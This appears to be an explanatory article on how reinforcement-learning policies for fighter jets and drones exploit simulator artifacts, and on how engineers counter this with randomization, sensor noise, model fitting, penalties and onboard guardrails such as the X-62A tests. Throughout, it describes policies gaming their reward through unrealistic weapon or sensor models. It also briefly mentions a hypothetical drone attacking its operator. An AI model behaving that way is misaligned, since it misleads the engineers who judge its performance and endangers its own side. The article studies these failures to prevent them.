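Most US allies have an additional legal duty under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified. The article requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful to use, but it leaves the method to each state and sets no standard for simulators. Allied forces' own test rules may go further.

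### Should a strange tactic count against a policy?

Some researchers don't want testers to reject all odd behaviour. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, want learned agents in wargames partly because human planners, as the economist Thomas Schelling observed, can't list the things that would never occur to them. An agent without decades of training in doctrine might find some of them. But they consider winning a game only the first step towards giving commanders useful insight.

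Whether odd behaviour is welcome depends partly on what the agent is for. Gorton and colleagues, at Norway's defence research establishment, see a use for creative agents in developing new tactics, but want opponents in pilot training to behave realistically. A pilot who practises against an odd enemy may be badly prepared for an ordinary one. Goecks and colleagues leave open how human-like a learned commander's strategies need to be.

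Critics of autonomous weapons see unforeseen behaviour as a danger in itself. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that learning systems can exploit opportunities their designers didn't foresee, so nobody can predict or explain their choices in advance as fully as he believes the law of war requires. He reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on such unpredictable weapons. As evidence of emergent behaviour, he links to OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, in which agents learned to surf on top of obstacles. Surfing would fail outside the game, so the experiment is better evidence that learning systems behave unexpectedly than that they invent effective new tactics.

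The two-step test can't settle this dispute because it doesn't measure predictability. A policy that dives every time a missile approaches may be easy to predict and still be exploiting an unrealistic missile model. Another policy may have a dozen tactics that all work in reality, but its commander may be unable to predict which it will use next. Passing the test should reassure an officer who worries that the weapon will fail, but it won't help a lawyer predict what the weapon will do near a village.

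A ban on strange tactics also would not prevent every accident that worries the critics. In the most recent case Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes, from July 2026, a Russian drone with experimental AI was sent to destroy propane tanks at a Ukrainian petrol station. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Nothing in this account suggests that the drone was using an unusual tactic.

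An explanation for a large advantage, even one that looks normal, helps testers narrow down what to check. Suppose the engineers believe the jet's climb works because the missile can't turn fast enough when a target crosses its nose at close range. They then know which part of the simulator to swap, and they can check their explanation against records of live firings. Without an explanation, they would have to suspect every part. In a simulator with as many known deficiencies as the F-35's, that could mean 65 swaps, each with several retraining runs.

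Testers don't have to discard a tactic they can't explain, but it is safer in a planning tool than in a weapon. If a planning tool suggests the climb, a squadron can ask a missile engineer about it, try it with a drone against an unarmed test missile, and drop it if it fails, but a jet flown by the policy in combat will use the climb the first time someone shoots at it.

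## How can training be changed so that exploits do not pay?

Once testers have traced a strange tactic to a simulator artifact, engineers have to stop the tactic from earning reward, or training will produce it again. They can change the simulator, what the policy observes, or how fights are scored, and the best choice depends on the artifact.

| Remedy | Artifact it mainly addresses | What a policy can still exploit |
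|---|---|---|
| Vary the simulator's parameters | Physics shortcuts caused by wrong values | Effects that have no parameter |
| Make observations noisy, late or incomplete | Sensor idealizations | Patterns in the simulated noise |
| Fit the simulator to flight data | Physics shortcuts | Conditions nobody has flown |
| Add penalties and hard limits | Engagement-rule gaps in safety scoring | Anything the rules allow |
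| Model weapons and endings realistically | Engagement-rule gaps in hits and losses | Errors in the new weapon model |

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization draws new simulator parameters for each episode, so a tactic that depends on one exact value works in some episodes and fails in others. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average score:

max E[J(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

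As before, θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and ξ for the simulator's parameters. The engineers choose p(ξ), the distribution of ξ. For example, they might let the aircraft's mass vary by 10% either way.

Suppose an unmanned jet survives 80% of attacks by slow missiles if it climbs towards them, but only 40% of attacks by fast ones. An ordinary turn survives 50% of either. If one episode in ten has a slow missile and the rest have fast ones, the climb survives 44% of attacks on average, and training selects the turn. If half the episodes have a slow missile, the climb averages 60%, and training selects the climb. Training favors the climb whenever more than a quarter of the missiles are slow, so randomization removes an exploit only if the simulated conditions it relies on are rare enough in the training episodes.

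Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured the effect on small racing quadcopters. They estimated each drone's parameters from manual flights, then trained policies in simulators that varied them by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. They trained another policy on much wider ranges that covered two different drones. The table shows how many gates each policy passed in 12 seconds with the smaller drone, over three flights.

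| Randomization | Gates in simulation | Gates in real flight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5 to 7 |
| 10% | 46 | 38 or 39 |
| 20% | 43 | 35 or 36 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 |
| Wide ranges for two drones | 42 | 31 |

The policy trained without randomization had the highest reward in simulation but was by far the worst in real flight. As in Muratore and colleagues' robot experiments, the results don't show whether that policy had exploited a simulator artifact, but randomization helped either way.

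This failure may not show up in simulation. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomization survived about as well in simulation as one trained with it. On the real robot, the policy trained without randomization caused strong vibrations, and the bicycle fell over immediately.

### The cost of too much variety

A policy that must work with every parameter in a wide range tends to become over-cautious, because it leaves room for the heaviest aircraft and the weakest engine even when the real aircraft is lighter and more powerful. In Ferede and colleagues' simulations, the policy trained with 30% randomization averaged 6.9 m/s, against 8.8 m/s for the one trained with none. In real flight, the policy that could fly both drones passed about a fifth fewer gates than the best specialist policy.

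A combat policy could become too cautious to be useful. Suppose an enemy missile reaches 100 km and the policy's own missile reaches 110 km. If training varies the enemy's range from 70 to 130 km and punishes losses heavily, the policy may learn to stay more than 130 km away, where it would be very safe but would never fire.

Too little variety also worsens performance. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges of variation for a walking robot. The error in its forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. For one small quadcopter, *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) recommends varying mass, inertia, motor behaviour and thrust by 10% to 20%. These figures are specific to those machines, so a fighter would need its own experiments.

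*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important parameters as accurately as is practical, randomizing only what remains uncertain, and testing the policy on settings held back from training. This is sensible for an aircraft that engineers can measure, but most of an enemy missile's parameters may remain uncertain.

### Randomization can't vary what is missing

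Domain randomization varies only the parameters that the designers included. The AlphaDogfight gun, for example, had a cone width, a maximum range and a rate of damage. Engineers could create 10,000 guns by varying these three numbers, and none would run out of ammunition. A policy that fired throughout a 20-second chase would earn reward with every one of them, though a real F-16 has enough rounds for about five seconds of firing.

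If a simulator doesn't limit ammunition, a programmer must first write code that counts the rounds and stops the gun when none remain. The simulator can then vary the supply, giving an aircraft 500 rounds in one episode and 300 in the next. The Dutch interceptor drone had a similar problem. Its designers varied the errors of its simulated camera but never included a false target, and the drone chased one on a real flight.

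Randomization also gives little protection outside the chosen ranges. Ferede and colleagues' larger drone responded more than twice as strongly to pitch commands as the smaller one. In simulation, policies trained for the smaller drone crashed the larger one in nearly every run, even when trained with 30% randomization.

### Noise, delay and missing information

Developers can correct for idealized sensors by giving the policy only the information that real sensors could supply. A tactic that needs the enemy's exact position then stops earning reward. The reward itself can still use exact positions, because the simulator computes it only during training. Van Hamersveld and colleagues, who built the Dutch interceptor, rewarded it for reducing the true distance to its target while the policy saw only estimates from a simulated camera.

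Tasbas, Sahin and Ure (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat*, show how much a policy can depend on exact information. They trained a policy to get behind an enemy in a simple two-dimensional dogfight and added random errors to the enemy's reported position. The policy's best score fell from 107 at the lowest noise setting to 44 at a setting 20 times higher and 19 at one 40 times higher.

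The policy then received the last eight observations instead of only the latest one. The scores at the two higher settings rose to 70 and 45, while the score at the lowest setting barely changed. Several observations help because independent errors partly cancel. Averaging eight readings of a stationary target would cut the typical error by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, but the gain is smaller for a moving target.

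Real sensor errors often don't average out. A detection program that mistakes an aircraft's fuselage for the whole aircraft may do so for many frames in a row, and averaging those frames preserves the mistake. Van Hamersveld and colleagues therefore gave their simulated camera an error that lasted about a second. They also grouped its missed detections into blind spells, which became more frequent with distance. By their formula, the camera detects a target in view about 73% of the time at 50 m, 40% at 150 m and 18% at 300 m. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), a drone simulator, recommends a sensor error that stays fixed for a whole episode.

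Delay should be treated the same way. According to *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym*, slow motors and late commands are usually the largest effects that simulators of small quadcopters leave out. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained racing policies with random delays of up to 40 milliseconds, and they flew real drones without further training. In a dogfight, an aircraft crossing at 600 ft per second moves 24 ft in 40 milliseconds. At 1,000 ft, the edge of the AlphaDogfight gun's cone was 17 ft from its centre, so a policy that aimed at the delayed position would miss.

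Noise slows learning, and too much of it can keep a policy from learning a tactic that good sensors would support. A simulated sensor that replaces perfect information can also introduce a new artifact for the policy to exploit. Many fighter radars ignore objects whose closing speed is near that of the ground, so pilots try to disappear by flying across the beam. If a simulator hides every aircraft with a closing speed below exactly 50 m/s, a policy may learn to hold 49 m/s and stay hidden for minutes, whereas a real radar would probably detect it occasionally.

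### Fitting the simulator to real flights

Engineers can address physics shortcuts by making the simulator more accurate. They record real flights, then adjust the simulator's parameters until its predictions match the recordings as closely as possible. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a small drone whose propeller blades can change their angle. They measured the delay in its actuators, estimated drag from recorded accelerations, and used thrust tests to model how blade angle affects motor speed. They also randomized the fitted values. The resulting policy performed flips on the real drone without retuning.

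Some errors remain after any adjustment, because the simulator's equations have the wrong form. Engineers can then add a learned correction:

next state = f(s, a) + g(s, a)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, f is the physics simulator's prediction, and g is a function trained to predict f's error. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich used such corrections in Swift, a racing drone. They recorded real flights, learned how the drone's motion and position estimates differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulation, and continued training. In 2023 they reported that Swift had won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots.

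A good enough simulator may make randomization unnecessary. *Crazyflow* (2026) trained policies to follow a looping path without varying the drone's dynamics. The policies still worked on a second drone, with a low battery, without one propeller guard, and with about 25% more mass. But Ferede and colleagues also fitted their simulator to flight data, and their policy trained without randomization failed. One plausible reason is that racing pushes a drone to its limits, where small errors matter more than they do on a set path. The drones and simulators also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

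Fitting a simulator to real flights takes flight time, and the result is accurate only in the conditions flown. Suppose a simulated jet loses 20 m/s in a hard turn and real jets lose 35 m/s. A correction trained on flights above 1,000 m will learn to subtract another 15 m/s there. At 50 m, where no one has recorded a hard turn, it might subtract 5 or even add 10. If this error improves the policy's results, the policy will learn to fly at 50 m. Engineers therefore need to record the new policy's flights, fit the simulator again and repeat the training.

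Fitting a simulator to recordings can also hide something the simulator leaves out. If the simulator has no wind and the recordings come from days with a headwind, the fitted drag will be too high. The simulator will match the recordings but be wrong on a calm day.

### Rules written into training

AlphaDogfight's published rules did not penalize collisions. Engineers can close such a gap in the engagement rules by adding the missing safety rule to training, either as a penalty or as a hard limit that ends the episode in a loss. Shield AI's engineers added such a rule, a cap on closing speed, after test pilots complained.

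As with the hypothetical drone that attacked its operator, a penalty works only if it is larger than the average reward gained from the violation. If a win is worth 100 points and passing within 500 ft of the enemy raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the violation gains 20 points on average, so a 10-point penalty won't deter it.

Limits can also keep a policy out of conditions that the simulator models badly. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, and its motion is then hard to predict. Van Hamersveld and colleagues penalized steep angles and ended the episode if the angle passed 60 degrees, rather than trying to simulate stalls accurately. Their policy therefore had little reason to explore flight that the simulator modelled inaccurately, but it also could not learn any useful manoeuvre that involves a stall.

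Another option is *run time assurance*, in which a safety program overrides dangerous commands during training. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), such a program helped a policy learn as well as protecting the simulated quadcopter it controlled. The policy had to keep the quadcopter stable while sending commands as rarely as possible. When the researchers removed the safety program and its penalty, the average interval between commands fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds, and a measure of how far the quadcopter strayed from its target tripled.

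*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) concludes that training with a safety program always carries the risk that the policy will come to depend on it. If the program stops every dive at 300 m, for example, the policy may never learn to pull up by itself. If the real aircraft's safety program acts later, or someone switches it off, the policy will have relied on protection that existed only in the simulator. Penalizing each override gives the policy an incentive to fly safely without the program.

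A policy trained only under rules that keep opponents 500 ft away may also be unprepared for a wartime enemy who comes closer, just as Banger was unprepared for Heron's head-on attacks.

### More realistic weapons and endings

To remove most of the head-on attack's false advantage, engineers would have to simulate the flight time of rounds, limit the gun's ammunition, and count a collision as a loss for both sides. They would also have to continue each episode briefly after a kill, so that rounds already in the air could still hit.

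Continuing a simulated fight after the first kill can change which tactic training selects. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1, and a draw or the loss of both aircraft 0. If the fight stops at the first kill, a head-on attack wins 80% of fights and loses 20%, for an average of 0.6 points. A more careful approach wins 60%, loses 30% and draws the rest, for an average of 0.3. Now suppose the fight continues, and in half of the head-on attack's wins the victim's last rounds also destroy the winner. The attack's average falls to 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The careful approach gives the enemy no such shot and still averages 0.3, so training would now select it.

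Lockheed trained its policy with tenfold health, and Pope and colleagues suspect that this made the policy break off its attacks too early. This suggests that such rules matter in practice too.

Realism slows the simulator. An F-16's cannon fires about 100 rounds a second, so if each round stays in the air for a second, the simulator must track about 100 rounds at once for each firing aircraft. The AlphaDogfight gun model needed only one short formula. Engineers can approximate a burst with a few representative rounds, but this introduces another artifact.

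Fixing one artifact can also expose another. Training selects the tactic with the highest simulated score, so when a repair removes the best exploit, the next-best one may take its place. In the invented example below, engineers first limit the guns' ammunition and give both policies each aircraft's remaining round count. They later hide the enemy's count. The numbers are win rates in percent.

| Tactic | Original simulator | Limited ammunition | Enemy's count hidden | Reality |
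|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire continuously from long range | 90 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Dodge until the enemy's gun is empty, then attack | 40 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Conventional turning fight | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The first repair closes a gap in the engagement rules, but the winning policy then exploits an idealized sensor by reading the enemy's ammunition counter, which no real pilot can do. After the second repair, fighting conventionally is the best choice. Over the two repairs, the winning policy's simulated score falls from 90 to 80 to 65 while its real win rate rises from 45 to 50 to 65, so a manager who saw only the simulated scores would think the project was getting worse.

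### Safety limits on board the aircraft

Engineers can also limit what a policy does in the air, whatever it learned in training. One method uses a *control barrier function*, whose value is positive while the aircraft is safe, and a controller that keeps that value from falling below zero.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system of this kind called Guardrails, which they tested on the X-62A in September 2024. The system has an escape manoeuvre ready at all times, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. It repeatedly calculates h, roughly the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began that turn now. It then mixes the pilot's command with the escape command:

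command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how sharply the system takes over. Far from any limit, h is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control. At the limit, h is 0, λ is 1 and the escape manoeuvre takes over completely. Suppose the pilot asks to roll towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second and the escape manoeuvre is a roll of 20 degrees per second the other way. At λ = 0.5, the aircraft still rolls towards the area, but at only 10 degrees per second, while at λ = 0.9 it rolls away at 14 degrees per second.

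The system has to look well ahead because a fast jet needs a lot of room to turn. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 250 m/s, the radius is about 3.7 km with a 60-degree bank and 1.7 km with a 75-degree bank.

Over five flights, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position, for example by flying above 22,700 ft, below 18,700 ft and through the edge of the permitted airspace. The guardrails passed all 14 test points. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the system used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The mathematical guarantee holds only for a simplified aircraft, modeled as a single point flying without wind. The system also stepped in earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down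 when the pilot kept pushing against a limit.

Guardrails supervised a human pilot in these tests, so they don't show how it would work with a learned policy. The method doesn't depend on who or what gives the commands, though, and a policy probably couldn't push much harder against the limits than a pilot ordered to break them.

Guardrails prevents unsafe flight but doesn't remove a tactic learned from a false weapon model. The unmanned jet might climb towards every missile because the simulated missile was too slow. If the climb stays inside the permitted airspace, below the ceiling and within the g-limit, λ stays near 0 and the safety system lets the jet fly the whole manoeuvre. A real missile would then hit the jet. To catch this, the system would need an accurate model of the missile, which engineers could have used in training.

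Safety limits can also interfere with a sound tactic. If the policy trained without them, an override in the middle of a dodge may leave the aircraft in a position that did not occur in training. Training with the same limits avoids this problem, but the policy may come to depend on them.

### Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements

DARPA's largest current effort on these problems is Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the successor to the programme behind the X-62A dogfights. DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) reported that the agency wanted both better simulation methods and better agents for beyond-visual-range fights between groups of aircraft. Aerospace America puts DARPA's investment in AIR at more than $132 million.

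According to DARPA's *AIR* page, the programme aims to build fast, accurate models that capture uncertainty and improve automatically with more data, and to develop agents that can act together in uncertain conditions. The models are also meant to account for deception and for incomplete knowledge of both the enemy and one's own side. For this modelling work, BAE Systems is using machine learning to build simulation models of existing sensors, weapons and electronic warfare systems, according to Design & Development Today's *BAE Systems lands $4M DARPA contract for tactical autonomy program*.

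DARPA doesn't describe how its models represent uncertainty. A common method is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. Suppose five models of a missile estimate that a jet will survive 38%, 39%, 40%, 41% and 42% of attacks if it turns normally. If it pushes into an outside turn, which few live firings have covered, they estimate 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%. The push has the higher average, 50% against 40%. But if training subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the normal turn scores about 39 and the push about 29, so the policy learns to turn normally.

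Penalizing a policy when five learned models disagree makes exploits less rewarding where the data are thin, which is where simulator errors tend to be. It also penalizes real discoveries, because a new tactic often leads to conditions that nobody has recorded. Engineers can at least use the disagreement to choose what to test next, perhaps by firing a missile at a drone that pushes. But models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. If no recording includes a jammer, all five models may agree closely and be wrong about a fight that has one.

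AIR moved to real aircraft in the summer of 2026. On 16 July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft carries a kit called VENOM, which lets a pilot switch between human and AI control and leaves the jet's core software unchanged. Apart from the kit, it is an ordinary fleet aircraft, unlike the X-62A.

Brigadier General James Valpiani, who then ran the programme, told Aerospace America that DARPA's earlier agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information. The new agents must use the same sensors, communications and aircraft dynamics as human pilots. He also said that all previous DARPA and Air Force research had used some form of simulation in place of a pilot's real experience. His claim is too broad where sensors are concerned, because an agent on the X-62A had intercepted real aircraft using real infrared data in April.

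The agents will start with dogfights, then fight one opponent at increasing distances, then two against two and finally four against four. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reported in August that DARPA would expand the flights to several aircraft over the next 12 to 24 months. Li and Castor's *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics* investigated whether machine learning could predict who wins simulated two-against-two fights between AIR agents. A win that such a model failed to predict would be worth checking for a new tactic or an exploit.

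The VENOM flights should expose any policy that depends on exact positions, but they will reveal less about weapons. Valpiani said the agents will use the same "weapons flyout models" (software that calculates where a missile will go) as the rest of the fleet. These models are probably far better than the AlphaDogfight cone, and human pilots already rely on them. But if one of them wrongly predicts how a missile follows an unusual manoeuvre, the F-16's software will score the manoeuvre as a success.
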